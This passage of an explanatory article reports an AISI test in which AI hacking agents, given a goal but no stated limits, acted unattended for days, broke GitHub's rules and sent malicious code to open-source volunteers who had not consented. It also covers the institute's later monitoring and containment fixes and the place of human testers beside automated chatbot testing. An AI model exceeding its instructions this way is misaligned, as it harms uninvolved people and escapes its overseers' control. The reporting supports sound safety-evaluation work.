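Some commentators suspected that such incidents were publicity for the developers' products. That suspicion is reasonable when a company makes the announcement, but AISI sells no models, and GitHub, where the agents acted, confirmed that they had broken its rules.

The Pentagon took more care with human hackers in 2016 than AISI took with its agents. The Pentagon set a written scope and agreed on an escalation process in advance, while AISI's agents had a goal but no stated limits. The agents also didn't face the hackers' risk of losing a bounty or going to jail.

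The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff shut down every run within an hour. But the agents' activity had begun on July 25 and continued through the weekend. General network monitoring raised the alarm, because nobody was watching the test itself. An agent can keep working unattended for days, while a bounty hunter's mistake may affect one system before someone calls.

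AISI's test also affected people who had not agreed to it. The developers had agreed to let AISI test their models, but they could not agree on behalf of the open-source project's volunteers, much as Iowa's court administration could not give permission on behalf of a county. One volunteer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

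The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed its test design, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now assumes that a capable agent may try to exceed its instructions. This is sensible, because people stay within a written scope partly because of what they could lose by breaking it.

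### What people still do better

Automated testing is the only practical way to measure rare failures. Suppose the housing office wants to know whether its chatbot treats 20 groups of tenants fairly in ten languages. Asking 300 questions for each combination would take 60,000 conversations, more than three times as many as the DEF CON event produced in 2023. People would get bored, and the office could not afford to pay them, but a program could hold those conversations repeatedly, including after every update to the chatbot.

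But the program needs questions to ask and a way to tell which answers are wrong. If another AI model writes the questions and grades the answers, it may miss the same problems as the chatbot, because both may have learned from similar text. A grader that doesn't recognise a caste stereotype will pass an answer that repeats it. Running more conversations won't correct this, but someone who knows the country might notice the stereotype in the first few.

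The best approach is probably to combine people and software. A tenant adviser could supply 50 real misunderstandings, a program could reword each one hundreds of times, and the adviser could check a sample of the grades. Shellphish did something similar at DEF CON in 2016, when its machine built on what people had typed. Hacking software has improved enormously since then, but people who have never applied for housing may still mistake a housing chatbot's worst answer for a correct one.
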